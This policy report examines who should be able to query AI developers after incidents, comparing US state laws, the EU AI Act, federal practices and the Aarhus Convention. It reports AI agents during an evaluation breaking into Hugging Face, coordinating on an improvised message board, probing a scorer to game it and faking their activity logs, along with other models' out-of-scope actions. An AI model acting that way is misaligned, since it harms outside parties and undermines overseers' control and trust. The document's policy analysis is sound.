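# Who should be entitled to query AI developers about incidents and model behaviour

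## What outsiders can find out after an AI incident

In July 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, was testing AI models internally when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. Most of what the public knows comes from documents that the two companies chose to publish, or from researchers to whom OpenAI gave access. Outsiders are usually in this position when an AI system misbehaves. The developer, the company that trained the model, holds the first-hand records of what the model did, such as logs, test results and transcripts of its reasoning. Governments see some of these records, often under a duty of secrecy, and everyone else depends on what a developer, an official or a victim decides to tell them.

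Environmental and freedom of information laws give the public a legal right to ask for information and receive either the information or a refusal with reasons. The breach raised the question of whether a similar right should apply to AI developers, and whether it should belong to anyone or only to people with a recognised stake in the answer.

### The Hugging Face breach

Hugging Face published the first public account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on 16 July. The company had found an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent, a model that carries out long chains of actions without a person directing each one. The agent had accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face saw no sign of tampering with public models and datasets, and had told law enforcement. It did not know whose model was responsible.

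Nor did OpenAI at that point. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the chronology that emerged later. Activity leading up to the breach began in May. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the intruder had accessed OpenAI's data. An internal alert went off at OpenAI on 19 July, staff found evidence the next day that their own models were responsible, and OpenAI said so publicly on 21 July.

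In that announcement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary. It said the models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that both had been taking an evaluation, a structured test of a model's abilities or behaviour. The evaluation, ExploitGym, measures hacking skill, and OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see the full extent of that skill. In updates on 28 and 29 July, OpenAI added that the unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for the public, that the models had also got into four accounts on other services, and that two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, would study how the models had behaved.

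The fullest accounts came on 26 August, when OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and METR and Redwood published a 91-page analysis. In July, OpenAI had said that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. After studying about 1,300 transcripts, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents already had a way of producing answers and mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. METR and Redwood also counted 1,200 agents exchanging some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and 700 of those agents later joined the attack. OpenAI's July announcement had credited its security team with discovering the activity, but the August report revealed that the company had been unaware of the breach for about a week.

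The August reports left gaps. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the prompt its researchers had given the agents, or any of the agents' real messages, though its staff had shown some at the Black Hat security conference on 5 August. OpenAI allowed the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, to describe the broad scope and terms of their engagement, but it could redact any other non-public information from their text. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, the researchers also agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards had been or how well the company had investigated and repaired the failure. The investigation covered 7 to 13 July in Forlini's account and 26 June to 13 July in Mission Local's. Both periods start weeks after the first irregular activity in May, so the independent inquiry did not cover what OpenAI knew in those weeks or what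 it did about it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) had set out a longer list of open questions in July, and the August reports settled only some of them.

### Publishing, reporting and answering

Information about an AI incident can leave a developer in three ways. The developer can publish it, report it to a government when a law requires it, or provide it in response to a request. After the breach, outsiders could read what the developer published and see part of what it reported to governments, but they had no right to have their requests answered.

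Proactive disclosure is publication that nobody has requested. OpenAI's announcement and technical report are both examples, and they contained dates, an account of the models' motives and an admission that earlier signals could have prompted a faster response. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found no broad duty in US law to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm, so OpenAI could have said much less. The weakness of proactive disclosure is that the developer chooses when to publish and what to include.

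The same weakness affects the system card, which describes a new model's tests and safeguards and is usually published when the model is released. OpenAI published one for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards that its own safety framework called for. OpenAI answered that the group had misread an ambiguous passage, and that OpenAI's own tests and its experts' judgment had shown the safeguards to be unnecessary. The Midas Project could dispute that conclusion in public, but it could not make OpenAI show its evidence. California's SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a transparency report on each new model (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts Broad AI Safety Measure Mandating Standardized Disclosure and Transparency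 Practices*, 2025), but it leaves most of the detail to the company.

Mandatory reports go to a government first. In California, there was no report of the Hugging Face breach. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", a narrow class of events that New York and Illinois define in the same words, and an official of the governor's emergency office told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold". In the European Union, Foo (2026) reported a Commission official's statement that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Anthropic's models had hacked into three companies during tests. The public learned only that the companies had notified the Commission. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the Hugging Face breach as reportable under the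 EU's AI Act but warns that future incidents may not be.

Outsiders' limited access is partly by design, because AI laws contain secrecy clauses. Under SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis, developers send the state confidential summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. An internal model carried out much of the July attack. Reporting to regulators also depends on the developer's willingness to do it. In September a Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the EU's AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company.

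The remaining option for outsiders is to ask the companies, as many did. On 10 August Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, and dozens of colleagues wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic requesting the logs of their incidents and answers to a set of questions. Both companies sent some information but neither released its logs, according to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026). Casar complained that Anthropic had not said how many times in the past year one of its internally deployed models had acted outside its authorised container, and he sent a second letter. *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the next attempt, in which Senator Josh Hawley sent 16 questions with a deadline of 1 October. A letter from a member of Congress creates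 no legal duty to reply, so the responses depended on the companies' goodwill and on how much they thought refusing would hurt them politically.

Officials who could compel answers were better placed. California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). The European Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies in August. Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) calls this the Commission's first regulatory move under the AI Act. By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). But only the authorities can use these powers, and the answers go to them. A journalist, an academic or a Hugging Face customer worried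 about their own data could write to OpenAI, but OpenAI was free to ignore them.

### The design question

A request could concern an incident or a near miss. An incident is an event in which an AI system's behaviour does harm, large or small. The breach was an incident because Hugging Face had to rebuild machines and replace credentials. A near miss does no harm but could foreseeably have done so. In late July the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking evaluation on controlled ranges, which imitate real networks. It later told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of the test in 19 cases, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. Those cases were near misses if they did no harm outside the ranges.

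The difference matters for outsiders because a near miss has no victim. Hugging Face could raise the alarm on 16 July because it was under attack, but when a model oversteps inside a laboratory and somebody stops it in time, no outside company is affected and able to report it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses because of the lessons they offer. In the brief's account, the public learned about the incidents of 2026 by chance or through voluntary disclosure, from independent research, companies' own announcements, the firms that rogue agents had breached, and government evaluators.

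A request right, meaning a legal entitlement to ask for specified information and receive either it or a reasoned refusal, would add a route that depends less on luck. The Aarhus Convention, a 1998 treaty on environmental matters, obliges public authorities to answer questions about the environment on roughly those terms. Under its no-interest rule, a requester, whether a person or an organisation, need not say how the matter affects them or why they want to know. Someone who asks a ministry about a factory's emissions does not have to live near the factory. The alternative is a standing gate, a condition that requesters must meet before their request counts. For example, a law could let only Hugging Face and the holders of the four other compromised accounts question OpenAI.

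Legislators who create a right to ask about AI incidents and model behaviour have to decide whether anyone may use it or only people who can show a sufficient interest in the matter. They cannot settle this separately from the right's other terms, because a right open to everyone may be worth little if whoever holds the records can refuse most requests, and a narrow one may be worth a lot if it covers raw logs. They also have to decide whether the developer or the regulator must answer, which records a requester can obtain, and when commercial confidentiality or security justifies a refusal. They have to consider whether the prospect of disclosure will make developers' own incident reports less candid. Finally, they have to decide how to treat requests that are vexatious, commercial or written by machines, and who can force an answer when none arrives.

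One argument for letting anyone query developers is that it is hard to know in advance who has a useful question or a stake in the incident. Hugging Face was directly affected by the breach, yet for five days it did not know which developer to approach. People further from the event have even less chance of proving that it affected them, because the proof is in the developer's records. Arnold and Llerena observe that many of the best questions about the breach came from employees of OpenAI and its competitors, from academics and from "online skeptics", few of whom would qualify if only affected or accredited people could ask. Restricting access also requires someone to decide who gets it. When OpenAI made that decision, it admitted capable investigators and agreed with them that they would not examine its own handling of the breach.

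Those who would limit the right argue that a competitor or a hacker could obtain anything an anonymous requester could. The logs of a successful intrusion, for example, record methods that worked. Hugging Face analysed its logs on its own machines, and considered it a benefit that none of the attacker's data, including the credentials in it, left them. METR and Redwood read the agents' raw reasoning under terms that let OpenAI redact what they published, and it seems unlikely that any developer would give the same 1,300 transcripts to anyone who asked. Limiting the right to vetted people might therefore reveal more important information than opening it to everyone. A developer's staff may also write less down if they expect competitors and litigants to read it. To encourage candour, GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, which shield a company from some of the consequences of reporting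 early and frankly.

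## What AI incident laws show the public

Legislators wrote today's AI incident laws mainly to inform governments. Developers report to officials, and the public gets at most a summary later. California's law has applied since January 2026, New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027, and the European Union is phasing in its requirements until 2028. The US federal government also asks developers to report, but so far no statute requires them to.

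### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires "frontier developers" to report incidents. It defines them as developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those that also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year have extra duties, such as publishing a safety framework, but smaller ones must still report incidents.

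Under section 22757.13 of California's Business and Professions Code, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

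Both deadlines run from discovery, so a developer does not miss them by being slow to notice an incident. OpenAI took about a week to notice the Hugging Face breach. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a longer delay at Anthropic, where a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. Even if SB 53 had covered that event, its 15-day deadline would have started only in late September.

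SB 53 requires a report to contain four items: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of a model. The developer may amend its report if it learns more, but does not have to. Arnold and Llerena list what they would want to know about the Hugging Face breach, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what prompts and incentives the models had, and whether similar events had happened before. A developer could file a complete report without answering any of those questions. OpenAI's public announcement in July, which named one of the models and the evaluation, went further than the four items require.

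Members of the public can also file reports. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where they and developers submit reports confidentially. The office must review developers' reports but doesn't have to review the public's. A member of the public has to explain why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, which is difficult without the developer's logs. Section 22757.13 gives that person no right to learn what the office did with the report, or whether the developer reported the same event.

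Nobody outside government can obtain the reports under the California Public Records Act, the state's freedom of information law, because SB 53 exempts them. The exemption also covers developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use and whistleblower reports from employees. It is a class exemption, which covers a whole category of records regardless of harm, so Cal OES does not have to show that releasing a particular report would help a hacker or a competitor. A report on a fault that the developer fixed years ago stays exempt. The attorney general and Cal OES may pass reports to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies after they "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security. SB 53 gives them no equivalent power to publish a report.

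California's constitution requires legislators who restrict access to public records to adopt findings that justify the restriction, and SB 53 includes such findings. Yet in the bill's opening findings, the Legislature declared that mandatory reporting is needed "to provide the government and the public with timely and accurate information". The California State Assembly analysis lists late amendments that made the bill more secretive. An earlier version would have made public the risk assessments for internally used models, which developers now summarise for Cal OES in confidence. The amendments also narrowed some types of critical safety incident to events that cause actual harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

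From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must produce an annual report of "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, leaving out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor, but the public will probably be able to read it too. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in its register of agency reports, has a column for a link to each year's edition. The report may contain very little. There will be nothing to aggregate if no developer has reported an incident. Even if some have, few companies train models of this size, so Cal OES can hardly describe an unusual event in detail without revealing which company was involved.

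KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* contrasts SB 53 with California's data breach rules, which require a hacked company to disclose the breach. A company whose own model does the hacking has no similar duty to the public. KQED asked how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to disclose it, and concluded that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could answer.

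Supporters of SB 53 see it as a start. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes an approach in which developers design their own risk practices and disclose evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report, which the Carnegie Endowment published in November, concludes that California still needs to ensure the government receives enough information on serious incidents. Under this approach, outsiders depend on how well officials check developers' claims.

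### New York and Illinois

New York's law, the RAISE Act, copies much of SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lists the same four items for a report and also lets the public submit one. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The deadline is much shorter, at 72 hours, and starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by putting off its determination. As in California, the limit is 24 hours when lives are at imminent risk.

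New York's secrecy terms are almost identical to California's. Incident reports and assessments of risk from internal use are exempt from the state's Freedom of Information Law, even after the office sends them to another government body. The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2028, a year after the law takes effect. It will go to the governor and named leaders of the legislature, and will contain anonymised and aggregated information and any recommended changes to the law.

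Members of the public cannot sue to make a developer report. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026) reproduces the enforcement clause, which rules out a private right of action (a right for individuals to sue over a breach). Only the attorney general can seek penalties, and only from developers above the revenue threshold. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but they face no penalty under this clause for failing to.

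New York has one way to tell the public more about AI incidents. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1429* (2026), the office may consider additional "reporting or publication requirements" by regulation, including for information after a critical safety incident. For example, the office could require a developer to publish an account of an incident once it had contained the danger. But the office doesn't have to act, and officials would still decide what developers published.

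Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). It comes into force on 1 January 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of technology laws. The enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. It has the same 24-hour rule as the other states' laws and, like them, bars private lawsuits. The first summary is not due until 1 January 2029.

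Illinois's secrecy clause is the longest of the three. Besides incident reports, risk assessments and whistleblower reports, it exempts unredacted audit reports and the auditors' working papers from the state's Freedom of Information Act. Neither California nor New York requires these audits. From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the law's rules on safety frameworks and transparency. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report.

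The public could learn something about incidents indirectly from the audit. A developer's safety framework must describe how it identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor must describe any material departure from the rules, which include a duty to follow the framework. A company that ignored its own procedures during a breach might therefore have to publish that fact, months later and in general terms. The developer makes the redactions, but it must describe their character and justify them as far as security allows.

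### Why the breach fell below the threshold

All of these state duties depend on the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in the three laws. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
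- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

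The Hugging Face breach injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion, so only the deception category could have covered it. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each of that category's conditions open to argument. They thought the models might have deceived OpenAI or might simply have used every available means of solving the task, since nothing public then showed whether the models had tried to hide. Deception became easier to argue in August, when an analysis by METR and Redwood found, according to Mission Local, that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

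SB 53 excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, which is narrower than KQED suggested when it reported that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of test OpenAI was running. ExploitGym measures hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena saw no sign that OpenAI had designed the test to provoke an attack on a real company.

The hardest condition to satisfy is the increase in catastrophic risk. The breach resembles two kinds of conduct listed in the statute, an unsupervised cyberattack and an escape from the developer's control, but such conduct counts only when it comes with a risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. Arnold and Llerena thought the breach "quite attenuated" from any such event because its cost was limited and no one was injured. A more alarmed reader could answer that an attack on a company by 700 cooperating agents is good evidence of what a later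 model might do to a power grid. The statute does not specify how strong the evidence has to be.

California's officials read the law narrowly. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told legislators in August that the breach did not meet the law's reporting conditions, and a spokesperson later told Mission Local that companies do not have to report every cybersecurity incident under SB 53. Neither explained which condition the breach had failed to meet. The California Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), summarised the duty as covering incidents that cause death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. It left out deception, the one category that might have applied. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying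 with SB 53.

The definition is also hard to apply when it matters. A developer may need a long investigation to learn whether a model deceived it or has become more dangerous, and Arnold and Llerena argue that the purpose of reporting is to produce that information. Meanwhile, the developer makes the first judgment from records only it holds. If it decides that an event does not qualify, the state has no report for anyone to request, and repealing the secrecy clauses would not change that.

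SB 53 defines a critical safety incident more broadly for whistleblowers than for company reporting. Under its whistleblower chapter, reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, property damage is enough when someone steals or tampers with a model's weights. The reporting duty requires death or bodily injury in the same circumstances. The theft of a model that led only to heavy financial losses could therefore be a critical safety incident under the whistleblower chapter but not under the reporting duty.

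Since the breach, several people have proposed lowering the threshold. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to have developers monitor for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. That would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face breach, and because it includes conduct that could do damage but hasn't, it might cover some near misses. It would probably not cover another event that Hoefer describes, in which an Anthropic model meant to fill in a practice form submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website. The department said that its systems were never compromised.

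Arnold and Llerena would go further and require a report whenever an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safety or security. They argue that a law can cover a wide range of events if the reports are short. GovAI, which also wants near misses covered, would add incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of serious incidents. California legislators were still working on the problem in late October, when they questioned AI executives and called for a set of safeguards that Leathley (2026) described as comprehensive in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations*. A lower threshold would give officials more reports, but the public would see the difference only in the annual summaries unless legislators also changed the secrecy clauses.

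### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate incident rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and for high-risk AI systems, which are used for sensitive tasks or as safety components in regulated products. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The provider must track and document relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, and report it to the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for such models, and to national authorities where appropriate.

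Article 55 requires only that the provider report "without undue delay", with no set number of days. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for a first report from companies that sign it: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Fuller accounts follow.

The European definition of a serious incident is much broader than the American one. It covers the death of one person, serious harm to a person's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. One of these must actually happen, so the definition would normally exclude a case where an engineer stops a model in time. The Hugging Face breach could qualify even though nobody was hurt, and OpenAI notified the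 Commission.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include some used in education and the courts. Providers must report a serious incident to the market surveillance authority, a national regulator, in the country where it occurred. They must report as soon as they establish a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement.

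The Article 55 duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it with fines since August 2026. Article 73 will have little practical effect for some time. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that EU legislators have postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. They did so in the 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The paper also points out that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk systems under the Act, so many incidents involving agents may never come under Article 73.

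Neither article gives the public a right to see a report. Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and others who apply the Act to keep what they obtain confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, and legal proceedings. Unlike the American clauses, it does not exempt all incident reports, so someone could still argue for access to documents that the AI Office holds. It also lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have agreed to keep it secret, so an American regulator could learn about an incident that a European journalist could not.

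GovAI also faults the EU regime for not requiring an independent external investigation or obliging developers to share the lessons of an incident with the rest of the industry. A good investigation would produce useful findings that outsiders could request.

### The federal position

The United States had no comprehensive federal AI law when Mission Local surveyed the field in September 2026. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman who had opposed California's first AI safety bill, was calling for a federal AI Safety Institute instead. The White House acted first, without legislation. In October, according to Hoefer, its new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, told developers to disclose any incident with their models immediately and repair the damage without delay. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War,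 to work out how companies should report breaches and other incidents to the government.

A day later, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. The agencies define a "super intelligence control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and thereby compromises the controls its operator set to limit the task or preserve human oversight. An event counts even if it affects no one outside the company. The definition excludes cases where an attacker's instructions were the main cause.

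This definition avoids most of the problems with the state threshold because it does not depend on injuries, deception or an estimate of catastrophic risk. The Hugging Face breach appears to meet it easily, and Hoefer thinks the visa applications closely resemble the kind of event it describes. The agencies also define a control near miss as an event that stopped short of an incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one, and they offer channels for sharing information on both incidents and near misses.

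They also ask developers to preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. A company that did this would have a far better record of an incident than SB 53's four items provide. But the practices are voluntary and the channels lead to the three agencies, so the public gains only the definitions. Hoefer also warns that a candid report is useful to plaintiffs and prosecutors, which gives companies a reason to write carefully.

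Federal action could also reduce what the states learn. All three state laws let a developer meet its reporting duty by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent or stricter. California does not require the federal rule to include reports to the state, so if Cal OES designated one, some incidents could be missing from its files and annual summary. New York requires the developer to send its office a copy of each federal report, and Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

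The table compares the regimes as they stand in December 2026, with start dates for those not yet in force.

| Regime | Who receives the report | Deadline | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Cal OES | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk to life or of serious injury | Reports exempt from the Public Records Act; anonymised annual summary to the Legislature and governor from 1 January 2027 |
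| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Reports exempt from the Freedom of Information Law; anonymised annual summary to state leaders from 2028; possible extra publication by regulation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Reports exempt from the Freedom of Information Act; redacted yearly audits under a duty that starts in 2028; anonymised summary to state leaders by 1 January 2029 |
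| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days for a first report under the voluntary code | No right to see reports; Article 78 confidentiality applies |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems, in practice from December 2027 or August 2028) | National market surveillance authority | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for serious infrastructure disruption or widespread infringement | No right to see reports; Article 78 confidentiality applies |
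| US federal practices (voluntary) | NIST, NSA and CISA | No statutory deadline; the Super Intelligence Force demands immediate disclosure | The published practices and definitions, but no right to see reports |

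## Rights to ask that are open to anyone

None of the AI incident laws gives the public a right to see the reports that developers file. By contrast, the Aarhus Convention, in force since 2001, lets people request environmental information without having to state an interest. Freedom of information laws in Britain and the United States have similar rules. The long record of these laws shows how a right to ask works when requesters don't have to qualify for it.

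### The no-interest rule in the Aarhus Convention

The treaty printed in full in the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (2005) obliges public authorities, under Article 4, to make environmental information available on request. Article 4(1)(a) requires them to do so "without an interest having to be stated". Article 2(4) defines the public as "one or more natural or legal persons", so individuals, companies and charities can all ask. Informal groups can too, subject to national law or practice. Article 3(9) prohibits discrimination by citizenship, nationality or domicile, or by the location of an organisation's registered seat or centre of activities.

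*The Aarhus Convention* (2014), a guide from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, under which states negotiated the treaty, states that officials may not require requesters to explain why they want information or how they intend to use it. Officials also may not refuse a request because the requester has no interest in the matter. The guide is not binding, and the treaty's Compliance Committee, which reviews complaints against member states, has stressed that it does not treat the guide as authoritative. However, the Committee's own findings agree with the guide on this point.

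Under the treaty, each person holds the right separately. According to UNECE, an authority does not fulfil its duty by giving information only to a few organisations that it picked at random or knows best. OpenAI's arrangement with METR and Redwood Research after the Hugging Face breach would not satisfy such a rule.

The ban on discrimination by nationality or residence would be important for AI because a few countries host most of the leading developers, while people everywhere use their models. If California gave only its residents a right to ask about incidents, it might exclude Hugging Face, which is based in New York. The ban has limits, though. In a Romanian case, the Compliance Committee found that an authority must hand over a translation it already has but does not have to produce one.

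Even under the no-interest rule, an authority may refuse a request if, for example, it is "manifestly unreasonable" or disclosure would harm commercial confidentiality. The duty to answer also applies to public authorities, not to private companies as such, so a law that let the public question AI developers directly would have to go further than the treaty does.

### Where the same treaty requires an interest

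The Convention also covers public participation in decisions, such as whether to permit a power station, and access to the courts, but it limits some of these rights to "the public concerned". Article 2(5) defines this group as people whom the decision affects or is likely to affect, or who have an interest in it. Environmental organisations that meet any requirements in national law automatically count as having an interest.

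| What a person wants to do | Who may do it |
|---|---|
| Request environmental information (Article 4) | Anyone |
| Appeal when an authority refuses or ignores the request (Article 9(1)) | Anyone who made a request |
| Receive early notice of a proposed project and see the case file free of charge (Article 6(2) and (6)) | The public concerned |
| Comment on the project (Article 6(7)) | Anyone |
| Challenge the decision on the project in court or before a similar body (Article 9(2)) | Members of the public concerned who have a sufficient interest or, in some countries, claim the impairment of a right |
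| Challenge other breaches of environmental law (Article 9(3)) | Members of the public who meet any criteria in national law |

UNECE estimates that the public concerned numbers in the thousands for a typical pipeline, and notes that authorities may count several hundred thousand people across several countries for a nuclear power station. *Case Law of the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (Schneider and Andrusevych, 2026) collects findings in which the Committee interpreted the term broadly. The term covers tenants as well as owners, and anglers and birdwatchers whose only stake is that they want the fish and nests to survive. When Spain extended the life of the Almaraz nuclear plant, the Committee included people in Portugal, 100 kilometres away.

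Countries have often tried to set narrower limits on who qualifies. Sweden once let an environmental association appeal against a permit only if it had at least 2,000 members, and only two associations in the country did. The EU's Court of Justice rejected the rule, partly because local groups are better placed to deal with small projects and could not rely on two large ones to act for them. The Committee criticised Belgian courts that had required environmental groups to show a direct and personal interest.

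Any standing requirement leads to disputes like these. The collection by Schneider and Andrusevych, which is limited to findings that offered new interpretations, has one entry on who belongs to "the public" (some community councils in Scotland do) and 11 on who belongs to "the public concerned". Some of the difference may reflect how many complaints concern planning decisions, but a right open to anyone also leaves little to dispute about who qualifies.

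### Why the drafters opened information and gated the rest

The treaty doesn't explain the difference, but its history suggests a reason. When states adopted the Convention, a 1990 EU directive already required authorities to give environmental information to anyone who asked, without proof of an interest. The drafters therefore had a working model of open access to information, but they had different models for participation in decisions. UNECE thinks the term "public concerned" may come from the EU's original directive on environmental impact assessment, and traces the idea of "being affected" to the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on projects whose effects cross borders. The other part of the definition, "having an interest", was familiar from national administrative law. Mason similarly says the drafting drew on ten years of environmental agreements within UNECE. The drafters seem to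 have largely kept the conditions that governments already knew.

Answering a request for a document takes officials some working time, but a court challenge can delay or stop a project that somebody else has paid for. Governments therefore had more reason to limit who could bring a challenge. Article 9(2) lets countries require challengers to show that a right has been impaired, if their procedural law already did so. Article 9(3) gives the parties what the Council of the EU calls a "broad margin" to decide which members of the public may go to court.

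A requirement to show standing is also easier to apply to planning decisions than to requests for information. A proposed plant has a known location, so officials can work out who lives downstream before anybody objects. Someone who requests information may still be trying to find out whether there is a problem.

The Convention lets anyone comment on a project as well as request information. It sets only minimum rights, so states may open the rest to everyone too. Latvia, for example, lets any private person challenge a decision in court. The treaty's standing requirements are better understood as concessions to national legal systems than as a principle that only affected people deserve a say.

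### Parallel rules in Europe, Britain and the United States

The EU replaced its 1990 directive with Directive 2003/4/EC to bring its law into line with the Convention. UNECE points out that the wording changed slightly, from not requiring applicants to prove an interest to not requiring them to state one. The old wording left room for an official to ask for a reason, as long as they did not ask for evidence of it. The new wording rules this out, which matters because a requester who has to give a reason may expect the official to judge it.

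In the UK, the Environmental Information Regulations 2004 implement the directive and require authorities to make environmental information available to anyone who asks. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 gives "any person" a right to other information held by public bodies, but the request must be in writing and include the applicant's name and an address for correspondence. Neither law requires applicants to show that they have a particular interest in the information.

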